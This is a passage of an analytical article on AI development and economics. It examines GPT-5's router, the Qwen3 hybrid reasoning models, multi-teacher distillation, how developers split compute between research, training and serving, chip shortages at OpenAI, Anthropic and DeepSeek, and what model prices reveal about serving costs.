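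GPT-5's router failed on launch day. Altman wrote the next day that the "autoswitcher" had been down "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. He didn't say which model had handled the requests, but it was probably the fast one. In the example, sending every request to the fast model doubles the wrong answers to 160 and cuts the cost by almost two thirds. Some of the public's first impressions of GPT-5 therefore reflected the broken router more than the models' abilities.

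The router also made free users more expensive to serve. A few days after the launch, Altman wrote on X that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically routing free users' requests to reasoning models. Free users then got the fast model by default and had to select reasoning themselves, although GPT-5 was supposed to make that kind of choice for them.

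### One model with two modes

A hybrid model uses a single set of weights to produce both quick and reasoned answers, so it needs no router to pick between models. The user or the software chooses the mode with a flag in the request.

Qwen built its Qwen3 hybrids this way. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training for the largest ones. In the first two, Qwen trained a reasoning model, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. In the third, called Thinking Mode Fusion, it taught that model to answer without reasoning as well.

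For the fusion stage, Qwen fine-tuned the model on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. The model wrote the examples with reasoning itself, and Qwen kept only the good ones, to preserve the model's existing skills. The examples without reasoning covered tasks such as coding, translation, creative writing and role-play, and left the space for reasoning empty. Qwen used flags to indicate which kind of answer the model should give, but left them out of some examples with reasoning so that the model would reason by default. The final stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following the flags.

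Qwen wanted a single model to avoid the cost and complexity of running two. The model can also answer from incomplete reasoning, which Qwen hadn't trained it to do, so software can interrupt it when it reaches the user's reasoning limit. A control like this would also have suited OpenAI's plan for different levels of intelligence.

Qwen published scores for Qwen3-32B before and after fusion, and again after the final stage:

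| Test | Before fusion, reasoning | After fusion, reasoning | After fusion, quick | Final, reasoning | Final, quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 28.5 | 81.4 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 31.1 | 65.7 | 31.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 50.4 | 68.4 | 54.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| CounterFactQA (spotting false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 64.3 | 68.1 | 66.4 |
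| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 73.2 | 85.5 | 86.5 |

Fusion lowered the reasoning mode's scores by 1.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The mathematics score is an average over 64 attempts at each of the AIME's 30 problems, so 1.9 points is little more than half a problem. But the model became much better at following instructions and noticing false premises in questions. The Qwen team suspected that training on a broad range of tasks had weakened the model's ability on complex problems, and accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

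The fused model also sometimes used the wrong mode. Qwen tested this with conversations in which the flag changed at random. The model scored 88.7 after fusion and 98.9 after the final stage.

The performance loss from fusion looks small in these figures, but they can't show whether fusion held back the quick mode. Qwen didn't publish scores for a version of Qwen3-32B trained only to give quick answers.

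### Qwen goes back to separate models

Qwen abandoned the hybrid design in July 2025, three months after it released Qwen3. It announced that it had "decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode" and would train the two kinds of model separately to get "the best quality possible", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Alibaba's new open source Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 beats Kimi-2 and offers low compute version*. In its documentation, Qwen attributed the decision to users' comments and "insights from further research". The newsletter Interconnects concluded that the convenience of serving one model did not justify the added difficulty of training a hybrid.

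Qwen replaced its largest Qwen3 hybrid with two models: an instruct model, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, and a thinking model. Both scored far higher than the hybrid. The table combines figures from Qwen's model cards for the two new models.

| Test | Hybrid, quick | Separate instruct model | Hybrid, reasoning | Separate thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 24.7 | 70.3 | 81.5 | 92.3 |
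| GPQA | 62.9 | 77.5 | 71.1 | 81.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 75.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 84.4 |

The split doesn't explain all of this improvement. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the instruct model scored 54.3, compared with 12.2 for the hybrid's quick mode. Separating two styles of answer shouldn't teach a model that many facts, so Qwen must have changed other parts of the training too.

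The instruct model may also no longer be quick. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a much smaller non-reasoning model from the same family. It got 63% of the AIME 2024 problems right but used almost 10,000 tokens per answer, because it reasoned at length in the answer itself instead of in a separate block. If the large instruct model does the same, much of its 46-point gain on AIME 2025 comes from longer answers.

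Users again had several models to choose from. VentureBeat's *It's Qwen's summer* reports that Qwen released a large coding model alongside the new thinking model. The thinking model in each pair was not always the better one. In *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, Willison (2025) asked a smaller pair to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and was surprised that the reasoning version did worse than the other. This was a single drawing test, but it illustrates why users might struggle to pick the right model themselves.

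### Measuring the interference

A fair test of hybrids has to start from the same model and change only the training data. In a 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues did this by fine-tuning three copies of a model with about 7 billion parameters, each on 80,000 examples. One copy was trained only on reasoned answers, one only on quick answers, and one on a mixture of the two.

The hybrid's reasoning mode scored 86.1% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, against 86.7% for the model trained only to reason. On AIME it scored 29.3% against 33.3%. Only about 44,000 of the hybrid's 80,000 training examples included reasoning, and the rest were quick answers, so the four-point loss on AIME may reflect fewer reasoning examples rather than interference between the two modes.

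In quick mode, the hybrid scored 77.4% on MATH500, against 53.1% for the model trained only on quick answers. But its answers averaged 2,971 tokens instead of 430, and they were full of words like "wait" and "hmm", which reasoning models write when they check their work. On the harder AIME problems, this leakage of reasoning into quick mode nearly disappeared, and the hybrid got only 5% right. A developer would struggle to predict the cost of such a model or promise customers a fast response.

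Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoned examples dominate the training because they give the model denser and stronger learning signals, but say they haven't tested this explanation. They found several ways to reduce the leakage, including using more quick examples, taking the quick and reasoned examples from different questions, and teaching the model to reason before adding the quick mode. Together these changes cut the average quick answer on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens to 585.

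*Path-Lock Expert* (Wang and colleagues) went further and gave each mode some weights of its own. It duplicated the feed-forward layers, which hold a large part of a language model's parameters, and shared everything else. The flag decides which copy handles the whole answer. Compared with the earlier training recipe, and starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, this raised quick-mode accuracy on AIME 2024 from 35.3% to 44.7% and halved the length of the answers. Reasoning-mode accuracy fell slightly, from 61.3% to 60.0%. The quick mode was no more accurate on three other tests, so the main benefit is shorter answers. The method partly undoes the merger, since it produces two models that share about half of their weights.

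Developers kept building hybrids despite these problems. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* lists DeepSeek-V3.1 and versions of Google's Gemini as examples. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) compares the thinking and non-thinking modes of newer Qwen models, including Qwen3.7-Max. This suggests that Qwen has probably returned to the design it dropped, although the two modes could also be separate models under one name.

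### Teaching one model from many specialists

Developers can also start by training specialised copies of a model, such as one for mathematics, another for coding and another for web search, without worrying about what each copy forgets. They then transfer all of these skills to a single model.

Averaging the weights is the simplest way to do this. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining a reasoning model with a quick one by the formula

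θ = α θ_think + (1 − α) θ_quick

where θ stands for all of a model's weights and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, each weight in the new model is halfway between its values in the two originals. This takes almost no computation, but an average of two good models isn't necessarily a good model. The A.X K1 team therefore used it only as a starting point and fine-tuned the result, partly to stop the model confusing its two modes.

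Distillation takes more work. The obvious method is to fine-tune a student model on answers from the specialists, which act as teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the student trains only on the teachers' text, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes, which put it in situations that its training didn't cover.

Several developers now have the student write the answers instead, a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Xiaomi used it for MiMo-V2-Flash. The student answers a question, and the software passes the answer to the teacher for that subject. For each token the student wrote, the teacher works out how likely it would have been to write the same token at that point. The student then gets a reward for the token:

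reward = log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the reward is about +0.59 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward is about −1.61 and training makes the token less likely. The student gets a reward for every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one reward for the whole answer.

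Distillation takes little compute once the teachers exist. In Qwen's comparison on Qwen3-8B, on-policy distillation from a larger model took 1,800 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) and raised the AIME 2024 score from 55.0 to 74.4. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6. These figures don't include the compute used to train the teacher.

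In Xiaomi's results, the student beat the best teacher on eight of twelve tests and fell short on four, although Xiaomi claims that its method preserves the peak performance of the strongest teacher in every domain. The table shows six of the twelve tests. In its last two rows, the best available teacher was the student itself before distillation.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
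|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student model gained nearly all of the improvement available from its teacher models in mathematics and programming, but less than a third of it in web search. Its creative writing got worse.

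Xiaomi made the web-search teacher by supervised fine-tuning and the mathematics and programming teachers by reinforcement learning, a difference that may matter. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an experiment with five subjects. The student matched a finance teacher trained by reinforcement learning, but struggled to learn from tool-use and medical teachers trained by fine-tuning. A likely reason is that fine-tuning on outside examples moves a teacher further from the student's way of writing, which makes its judgements of the student's text less useful. The paper's remedy is to merge some of the teachers' weights into the student to bring it closer to them.

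Newer systems use many more teachers. DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Solar Open 2 had twelve, each with 250 billion parameters. They couldn't all fit on the chips at once, so the developers stored copies of all twelve in ordinary memory and loaded one at a time as needed. Developers also differ in how much of a teacher's output they use. DeepSeek compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, while *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a system with four teachers that keeps each teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest together.

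It isn't settled whether combining specialist models requires such complex methods. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning on the teachers' own answers works as well when carefully tuned, and that merging weights achieves most of the gains. If that holds for the largest models, developers can combine specialists more simply.

### From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4

A company can also release a specialist model as a product before merging it into a general one. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, on 5 February 2026. Four weeks later, on 5 March, it released GPT-5.4, a general model that it said incorporated the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex.

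Four weeks is very little time to train and test a general model, so OpenAI had probably been working on Codex and GPT-5.4 at the same time. It may have distilled Codex into GPT-5.4, reused Codex's training data, or developed both models from a common checkpoint. The release dates are consistent with all three explanations.

GPT-5.4 was also much better at using a computer than GPT-5.2, the previous general model. It scored 75% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating desktop software, up from 47.3%. That comparison leaves out Codex, so it doesn't show how much of the gain was new in March. An estimate of OpenAI's progress based on its releases would be too high if it counted the same coding improvement twice, once for the specialist and once for the general model.

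This merger was probably easier than the one OpenAI attempted in 2025. GPT-5.4 came out in two versions, Thinking and Pro, so OpenAI was adding a specialist model's skills to a model that already reasoned. OpenAI didn't have to make the same model give good quick answers too.

### Was integration harder than OpenAI expected?

Altman claimed that integration was hard and that it was harder than OpenAI had expected. The first claim has good support from outside the company. Qwen released a hybrid model in the same month as Altman's post and gave up on the design before GPT-5 came out. Qwen had no reason to make excuses for OpenAI, and by abandoning a design it had advertised, it admitted a problem it could have kept quiet about. The experiments by Wang and colleagues also suggest that integration is hard, though they used models far smaller than OpenAI's.

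A merged product was still possible, though quality and cost made it difficult. Qwen lost only a point or two on its hardest tests when it combined the two modes, and other companies were selling hybrid models in 2025. OpenAI could probably have released one that spring if it had accepted slightly weaker reasoning and some wordy quick answers.

GPT-5's router doesn't show that OpenAI tried and failed to merge its models, since a company that had always planned to use a router would also have shipped one. In February 2025 Altman described GPT-5 as a system that would combine much of OpenAI's technology, which didn't necessarily mean a single model. If OpenAI had intended to use a router from the start, the difficulty he mentioned in April may have been in making the router, the tools and the subscription levels work together. Part of the system broke on launch day despite four extra months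 of work, which shows that making the parts work together was hard too.

Releasing o3 and o4-mini separately may even have helped OpenAI prepare the router. OpenAI trains the router partly on when users switch models, and for almost four months ChatGPT's subscribers could switch between GPT-4o and the new reasoning models. OpenAI hasn't said that it used those choices, and it already had similar data from o1, so the benefit may have been small.

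The second claim depends on what OpenAI had expected, which only its internal plans could show. Its public forecasts offer limited support for it. In February Altman said only that GPT-5 was months away, and it came out almost six months later, so that forecast wasn't wrong. On launch day OpenAI said it planned to combine the fast and reasoning models "in the near future", but seven months later it was still selling GPT-5.4 Thinking under a separate name.

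## Computing capacity for training and serving

The last reason Altman gave for delaying GPT-5 was that OpenAI wanted more computing capacity before the launch. Developers use the same chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), to test research ideas, train finished models, and serve those models to customers. A company that is short of chips can do more of one only by doing less of another, so it may have to delay releasing a finished model.

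### How OpenAI divided its computing

OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its computing spending between training and serving, but Epoch AI estimated the split for 2024 from figures that OpenAI had shown investors and that later reached the press. The figures included $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving, and $1 billion for research computing, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the research cost was spread over two years, for a total of $2 billion, and added that to training because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two categories. That gives $5 billion for research and development.

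Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went on final training runs, those that directly produced models OpenAI released or announced. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give a cost of roughly $400 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that all of OpenAI's final runs made up 9.6% of its spending on research and development computing, or about $480 million.

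| Use of computing at OpenAI, 2024 | Estimated cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models | $4.5 billion | about two thirds |
| Serving | $1.8 billion | about a quarter |

These numbers are rough. The documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the rest of the year, and the serving figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. The table also measures spending, and because chips sit idle more often during experiments, experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

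Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public. Final training runs took 12.3% of research and development computing at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. A company behind the frontier can copy what worked for others, so it should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of its computing for final runs. MiniMax's share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

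A flagship model's final training run uses only a small share of the chips that could otherwise serve customers. When OpenAI says it lacks the capacity to serve a model, research is the main competing use of its chips.

OpenAI's accounts for 2025, first reported in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, suggest that it still spent more on research than on serving. According to TechSpot, research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion, and the cost of revenue, which is probably largely serving, rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion. The research figure includes salaries, so it isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. In August 2025, Altman told reporters that most of what OpenAI was building out was for inference (Willison, 2025). That may have been true of the data centres under construction, but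 it wasn't true of that year's spending.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less training than GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, OpenAI had used around 100 times more training computation for each whole-numbered GPT generation than for the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke this pattern and probably used less than even GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor.

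According to Epoch AI, developers used to spend about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training. With the reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024, tripling spending on post-training began to improve performance at least as much as tripling spending on pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data and that the saving varies by benchmark.

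OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 to produce a large reasoning model. But in reinforcement learning the model must generate many answers, and a larger model needs more chips and more time for each. Researchers also need suitable training problems and repeated experiments to find settings that work. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time for this, because Anthropic was ahead in coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could.

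GPT-4.5's size had already made it difficult to train. In Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explains that no single cluster had enough computing capacity, so the company had to train the model across several. The result was also disappointing for its cost. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, told Axios in *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) that o1 beat GPT-4.5 on most problems, so pretraining was not the best use of computation that year.

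A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, which would have mattered to a company worried about demand. Epoch AI is unsure how much this influenced OpenAI, since the company could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one. Even with a smaller final run, GPT-5 may still have been expensive to develop. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's spending on research and development computing to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

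If this analysis is right, the capacity OpenAI was waiting for in April 2025 must have been for experiments or, as Altman said, for customers, rather than for an enormous training run.

### How many chips it takes to answer everyone

A developer can estimate the chips it needs for serving with a simple division:

chips needed = peak tokens per second ÷ tokens per second per chip

Suppose 100 million people each ask for 10 answers a day, and an answer averages 1,000 tokens. That makes a trillion tokens a day, or about 11.6 million per second. Usage varies over the day, so suppose it peaks at twice the average, or about 23 million tokens per second. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens per second, the company needs about 23,000 chips.

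The number of tokens a chip can produce per second depends mostly on memory. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights and the stored data for the conversation so far, which grows with every token. Suppose a hypothetical chip has 80 gigabytes of memory that it can read at 4,000 gigabytes per second, and the model's weights fill 60 gigabytes. With a single user whose conversation takes up 1 gigabyte, the chip reads 61 gigabytes per token and produces about 66 tokens per second.

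Reading the weights takes nearly all of that time, and the chip can use one reading for many users at once, which is called batching. The 20 gigabytes left over hold 20 conversations. The chip then reads all 80 gigabytes 50 times per second and gives each user one token per reading, for a total of 1,000 tokens per second. Each user's answer arrives about a quarter more slowly, but the chip produces 15 times as many tokens.

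Bigger models cost more to serve. In the same example, if the weights filled 70 gigabytes, there would be room for only 10 conversations, and output would fall by half. Much larger models have to be split across many chips, which lose time exchanging results. Every token also takes about two arithmetic operations for each parameter the model uses, and batching doesn't reduce that. Arithmetic is not yet the limit in this example, since generating 1,000 tokens per second with 60 billion parameters takes about an eighth of the peak speed that Denain and Wu give for Nvidia's H800.

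Reasoning raises demand for tokens and lowers each chip's output. If the model writes five times as many tokens per answer, peak demand rises fivefold. If the longer conversations fill 2 gigabytes each, a chip has room for 10 users instead of 20 and produces 500 tokens per second. The two effects multiply, so the company needs about 230,000 chips to answer the same questions from the same users. Epoch AI converts the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres into the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million chips, which also have to do all of the company's research.

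OpenAI faced a similar problem in 2025, when GPT-5 brought reasoning to people who had rarely used it. The router was one way to limit the added computing load, because it avoided using extra tokens on easy questions.

### OpenAI runs out of GPUs

A chip shortage visibly changed the release of GPT-4.5. OpenAI had planned to give the model to Plus and Pro subscribers at the same time, according to TechSpot. But on launch day Altman wrote that the company was "out of GPUs", and in ChatGPT only Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, got it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman* reports that he promised to add tens of thousands of GPUs the next week and then open GPT-4.5 to Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month. All Plus subscribers had it six days after the launch.

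Altman's explanation is more believable than most because the forecast he gave with it proved right. Delays of this kind can also be short. ChatGPT Plus subscribers waited less than a week, while OpenAI put GPT-5 off for months.

GPT-4.5 remained expensive to run. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* cites rumours that models like GPT-4o use as few as 60 billion parameters for each token, and estimates about 600 billion for GPT-4.5. A tenfold difference in size would explain much of the price gap, but not all. Few customers wanted such an expensive model, and with fewer users on each chip, OpenAI would have gained less from batching. It may also have set the price high to limit demand while chips were scarce.

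On 14 April 2025, ten days after the change of plans, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that they would lose access to GPT-4.5, saying that the new GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many important tasks at a much lower price. A news report reprinted by Ammon News quotes a second reason, that OpenAI wanted "to prioritize building future models". That is an unusually direct admission that the company was moving chips from customers to researchers. GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT for paying subscribers. OpenAI at first offered GPT-4.1 only to developers and not in ChatGPT, which an analyst told TechTarget might be another sign of a shortage.

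GPT-5 went to hundreds of millions of people on its first day, and Altman said that traffic from developers doubled within 48 hours. "We're out of GPUs," he told reporters, according to Gizmodo. He had expected heavy demand, but after four more months of preparation OpenAI still didn't have enough chips to meet it.

At the same dinner with reporters in August 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity". Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, took him to mean that OpenAI couldn't offer them broadly. The formula makes this plausible. A model that needs ten times as many chips per answer may be practical to offer to a few thousand people but impossible to offer to the 700 million who used ChatGPT each week.

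But Altman had reasons to say so, since he was defending a launch that many users disliked and telling the same reporters to expect OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centres. He didn't name the models or say whether OpenAI had finished and tested them. GPT-5.1, which followed in November, scored no higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, so if OpenAI had a clearly better model that lacked only chips, it didn't release it then. The remark is better evidence of a chip shortage, which the GPT-5 launch confirmed, than of a model ready for release.

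The shortage continued into 2026. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. In August 2026, Sachin Katti, the executive in charge of OpenAI's computing, still said, "If anything, we should have bought a lot more" (Fortune, 2026).

### Anthropic underestimates its own growth

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported in May. Anthropic had planned its capacity for growth of 10 times a year.

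Growing 80-fold in a year means tripling each quarter, while growing 10-fold means increasing by about 78% each quarter. If Anthropic started January with just enough chips and added more as planned, demand would have been about 68% above capacity by the end of March. It couldn't correct the mistake quickly. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that developers have to book much of their computing years ahead, before they know how much customers will use. Anthropic can buy more at short notice, but usually at a higher price per unit.

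Anthropic confirmed the shortage when it filed to go public in October 2026, saying it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Companies can face legal claims over misleading statements in such a filing, so this is stronger evidence than a remark at a launch. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that second-quarter revenue was 1,368% higher than a year earlier, while computing costs were only 300% higher.

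Anthropic used at most 27% of its computing to serve paying customers in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.38 billion on that and, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, at least $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude. Moving a tenth of that $5.93 billion to serving customers would have raised capacity for them by about a quarter. The filing describes computing as one shared resource, so Anthropic could have moved at least some of it, and the shortage its customers felt resulted partly from how it chose to divide its computing.

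The filing also suggests why Anthropic protected its research. Zvi concludes from it, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the core of the business plan is to have AI help build its own successors, and that Anthropic believes it will otherwise lose to rivals. A company that believes this will accept slow service and disappointed customers for some time.

The shortage did not stop Anthropic from releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February, in the middle of the quarter when it grew faster than it had planned. A new model can relieve a shortage if it does the same work with fewer chips. Growth in demand can also slow. By Zvi's figures, revenue rose about two and a half times from the first quarter to the second, but only 45% from the second to the third. The later rate amounts to a little over fourfold growth a year, well below the tenfold growth Anthropic had once planned for. Zvi attributes the slowdown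 to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with its rivals' models. A developer that had bought enough chips to sustain the growth of early 2026 would have had far too many by the autumn.

### DeepSeek and the wrong kind of chip

DeepSeek's problem may have been the type of chip more than the number. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model, then expected to be called R2. According to the report, the company had tried to train it on Ascend chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, but returned to Nvidia chips for training after repeated technical problems. DeepSeek released its next generation, V4, in April 2026. The newspaper's account supports a delay in 2025, but it can't explain the whole wait until V4.

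The final training run for V4-Pro did not need a huge number of chips. It took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which 3,600 to 8,400 H800s could have done in three months at the chip speed and efficiency that Denain and Wu assume for Chinese developers. Experiments would have needed several times as much computing if DeepSeek resembles the companies in their study, and serving customers would have needed still more. A chip shortage is therefore more likely to have slowed the earlier research or the preparations for serving than the final run. Outsiders don't know how many chips DeepSeek had, so chip supply is a plausible but unproven cause of the delay.

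### Rationing without a delay

A developer that is short of chips can release a model on time and restrict its use, most simply by limiting requests. OpenAI's subscriptions, for example, include five-hour and weekly limits on its models for longer work.

A company can also reduce the number of chips it needs by moving requests away from the busiest hours, because it must have enough chips for the peak. In the example above, perfectly even demand would cut the number of chips from 23,000 to about 11,600. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a 30% discount for requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% for those that can wait eight. These requests can run at quiet times on chips that would otherwise be idle.

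OpenAI also charges less for text it has already processed. Software that works through a long task resends the same instructions and history at every step, and OpenAI doesn't have to process that text again if it has stored, or cached, the earlier results. According to OpenAI's rate table, cached input costs a tenth of the normal price with GPT-6 Astra and a twentieth with GPT-6.1 Sol.

Custom chips take much longer to help. OpenAI was already developing its own chip with the chip company Broadcom when it ran short of computing capacity in February 2025. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, expects production of that chip, Titan, in the second half of 2026 and no savings before 2027. Anthropic buys Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's and AMD's. PitchBook thinks this mix makes serving models three to four times cheaper for Anthropic than for OpenAI, but neither company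 publishes the costs needed to check this estimate.

These measures help little if a model is too expensive for nearly everyone. The developer then has to make a smaller model and decide which of the two to release first.

### In 2026 the most expensive model came first

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September. In 2025 it had done the opposite, selling o3 and o4-mini for almost four months before GPT-5. OpenAI's rate table gives these prices per million tokens:

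| Model | Release in 2026 | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | $1.00 | $5.00 |

The new order does not necessarily contradict the idea that a shortage of chips holds flagships back. OpenAI was still short of chips when it launched Astra, but it did not release Astra as widely as GPT-5. GPT-5 became the default for everyone who used ChatGPT, including free users. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, partly for security reasons, and then to paying subscribers and developers. Its price was five times that of Sol, so it was never going to be used as much.

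According to the same rate table, GPT-6 Sol is the model behind "GPT-6" in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so the GPT-6 that OpenAI began rolling out to ChatGPT users worldwide on 7 October was probably Sol. If the prices reflect the cost of serving, Astra would have needed five times as many chips for the same number of tokens. OpenAI could launch its flagship early because it no longer had to give that model to everyone.

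OpenAI may also have had reasons other than capacity for releasing Astra before Sol and Luna. It reused Astra's training methods for those two models, so it may have had to get the methods working on the large model first. Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.1 two days before Astra, which gave OpenAI a reason to lead with its strongest product.

### Inferring costs from prices

Prices are the best public clue to what a model costs to serve, but they can mislead badly. Anthropic had a gross margin of minus 94% in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, so it spent $1.94 to earn each dollar. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar after serving costs in the first half of 2025 and 85 cents a year later. At those margins, serving something Anthropic sold for $10 would have cost an average of $19.40 in 2024, $8.80 in early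 2025 and $1.50 in early 2026.

Some prices also follow those of competitors. Willison (2026) pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI charged the same price for Astra as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. In November, OpenAI matched Fable 5.2's lower price too. Two companies with different models and chips are unlikely to have the same costs twice. Forkast interprets the first match as a truce to avoid a price war that would look bad to investors before the companies sold shares. It offers no evidence from inside either company, but the prices make some kind of matching very likely.

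For every GPT-6 model in the table, the output price is five times the input price. Output costs more to serve because a model can process many input tokens at once but has to generate its answer one token at a time. The cost ratio should vary with the size of the model and the length of the requests, so the uniform price ratio looks like a convention.

Price cuts are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% three weeks after launch. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that the company credited greater efficiency, but also that it was under pressure from cheap Chinese models. When GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrived in September at half their predecessors' promotional prices or less, OpenAI again said it was passing on savings from caching and inference, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models*.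 Yet it kept charging $4 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, twice the price of the new Sol. Better serving software should have made the older model cheaper to run too, so either the savings depended on the design of the new models or OpenAI wanted customers to switch.

Usage limits are an imperfect guide to computing capacity. Subscribers pay the same amount however many questions they ask, so each extra answer adds to the company's costs but not its revenue. That gives the company a reason to limit use, but limits also encourage people to buy a more expensive plan. Limits don't always move with prices, either. During the GPT-5.6 Sol promotion, OpenAI lowered the price per token and left the subscription limits unchanged.

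Price differences for the same model are easier to interpret because the answers are equally good. CloudZero, which sells cost-tracking software, reports that OpenAI halves Astra's price for customers who let their requests wait and doubles it for those who want faster answers. The fourfold difference suggests how much it is worth to OpenAI to batch requests and run them in quiet hours, though OpenAI will also charge impatient customers more simply because they are willing to pay.

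Anthropic claims in its filing that Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs them about 25% less than Fable 5 on typical workloads, while the company preserved its margins. If so, its own serving costs fell by about the same proportions within a few months. However, Anthropic chose which tasks to count as typical, and an average margin can stay level while the margin on one model shrinks.

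## Safety tests, safeguards and government review

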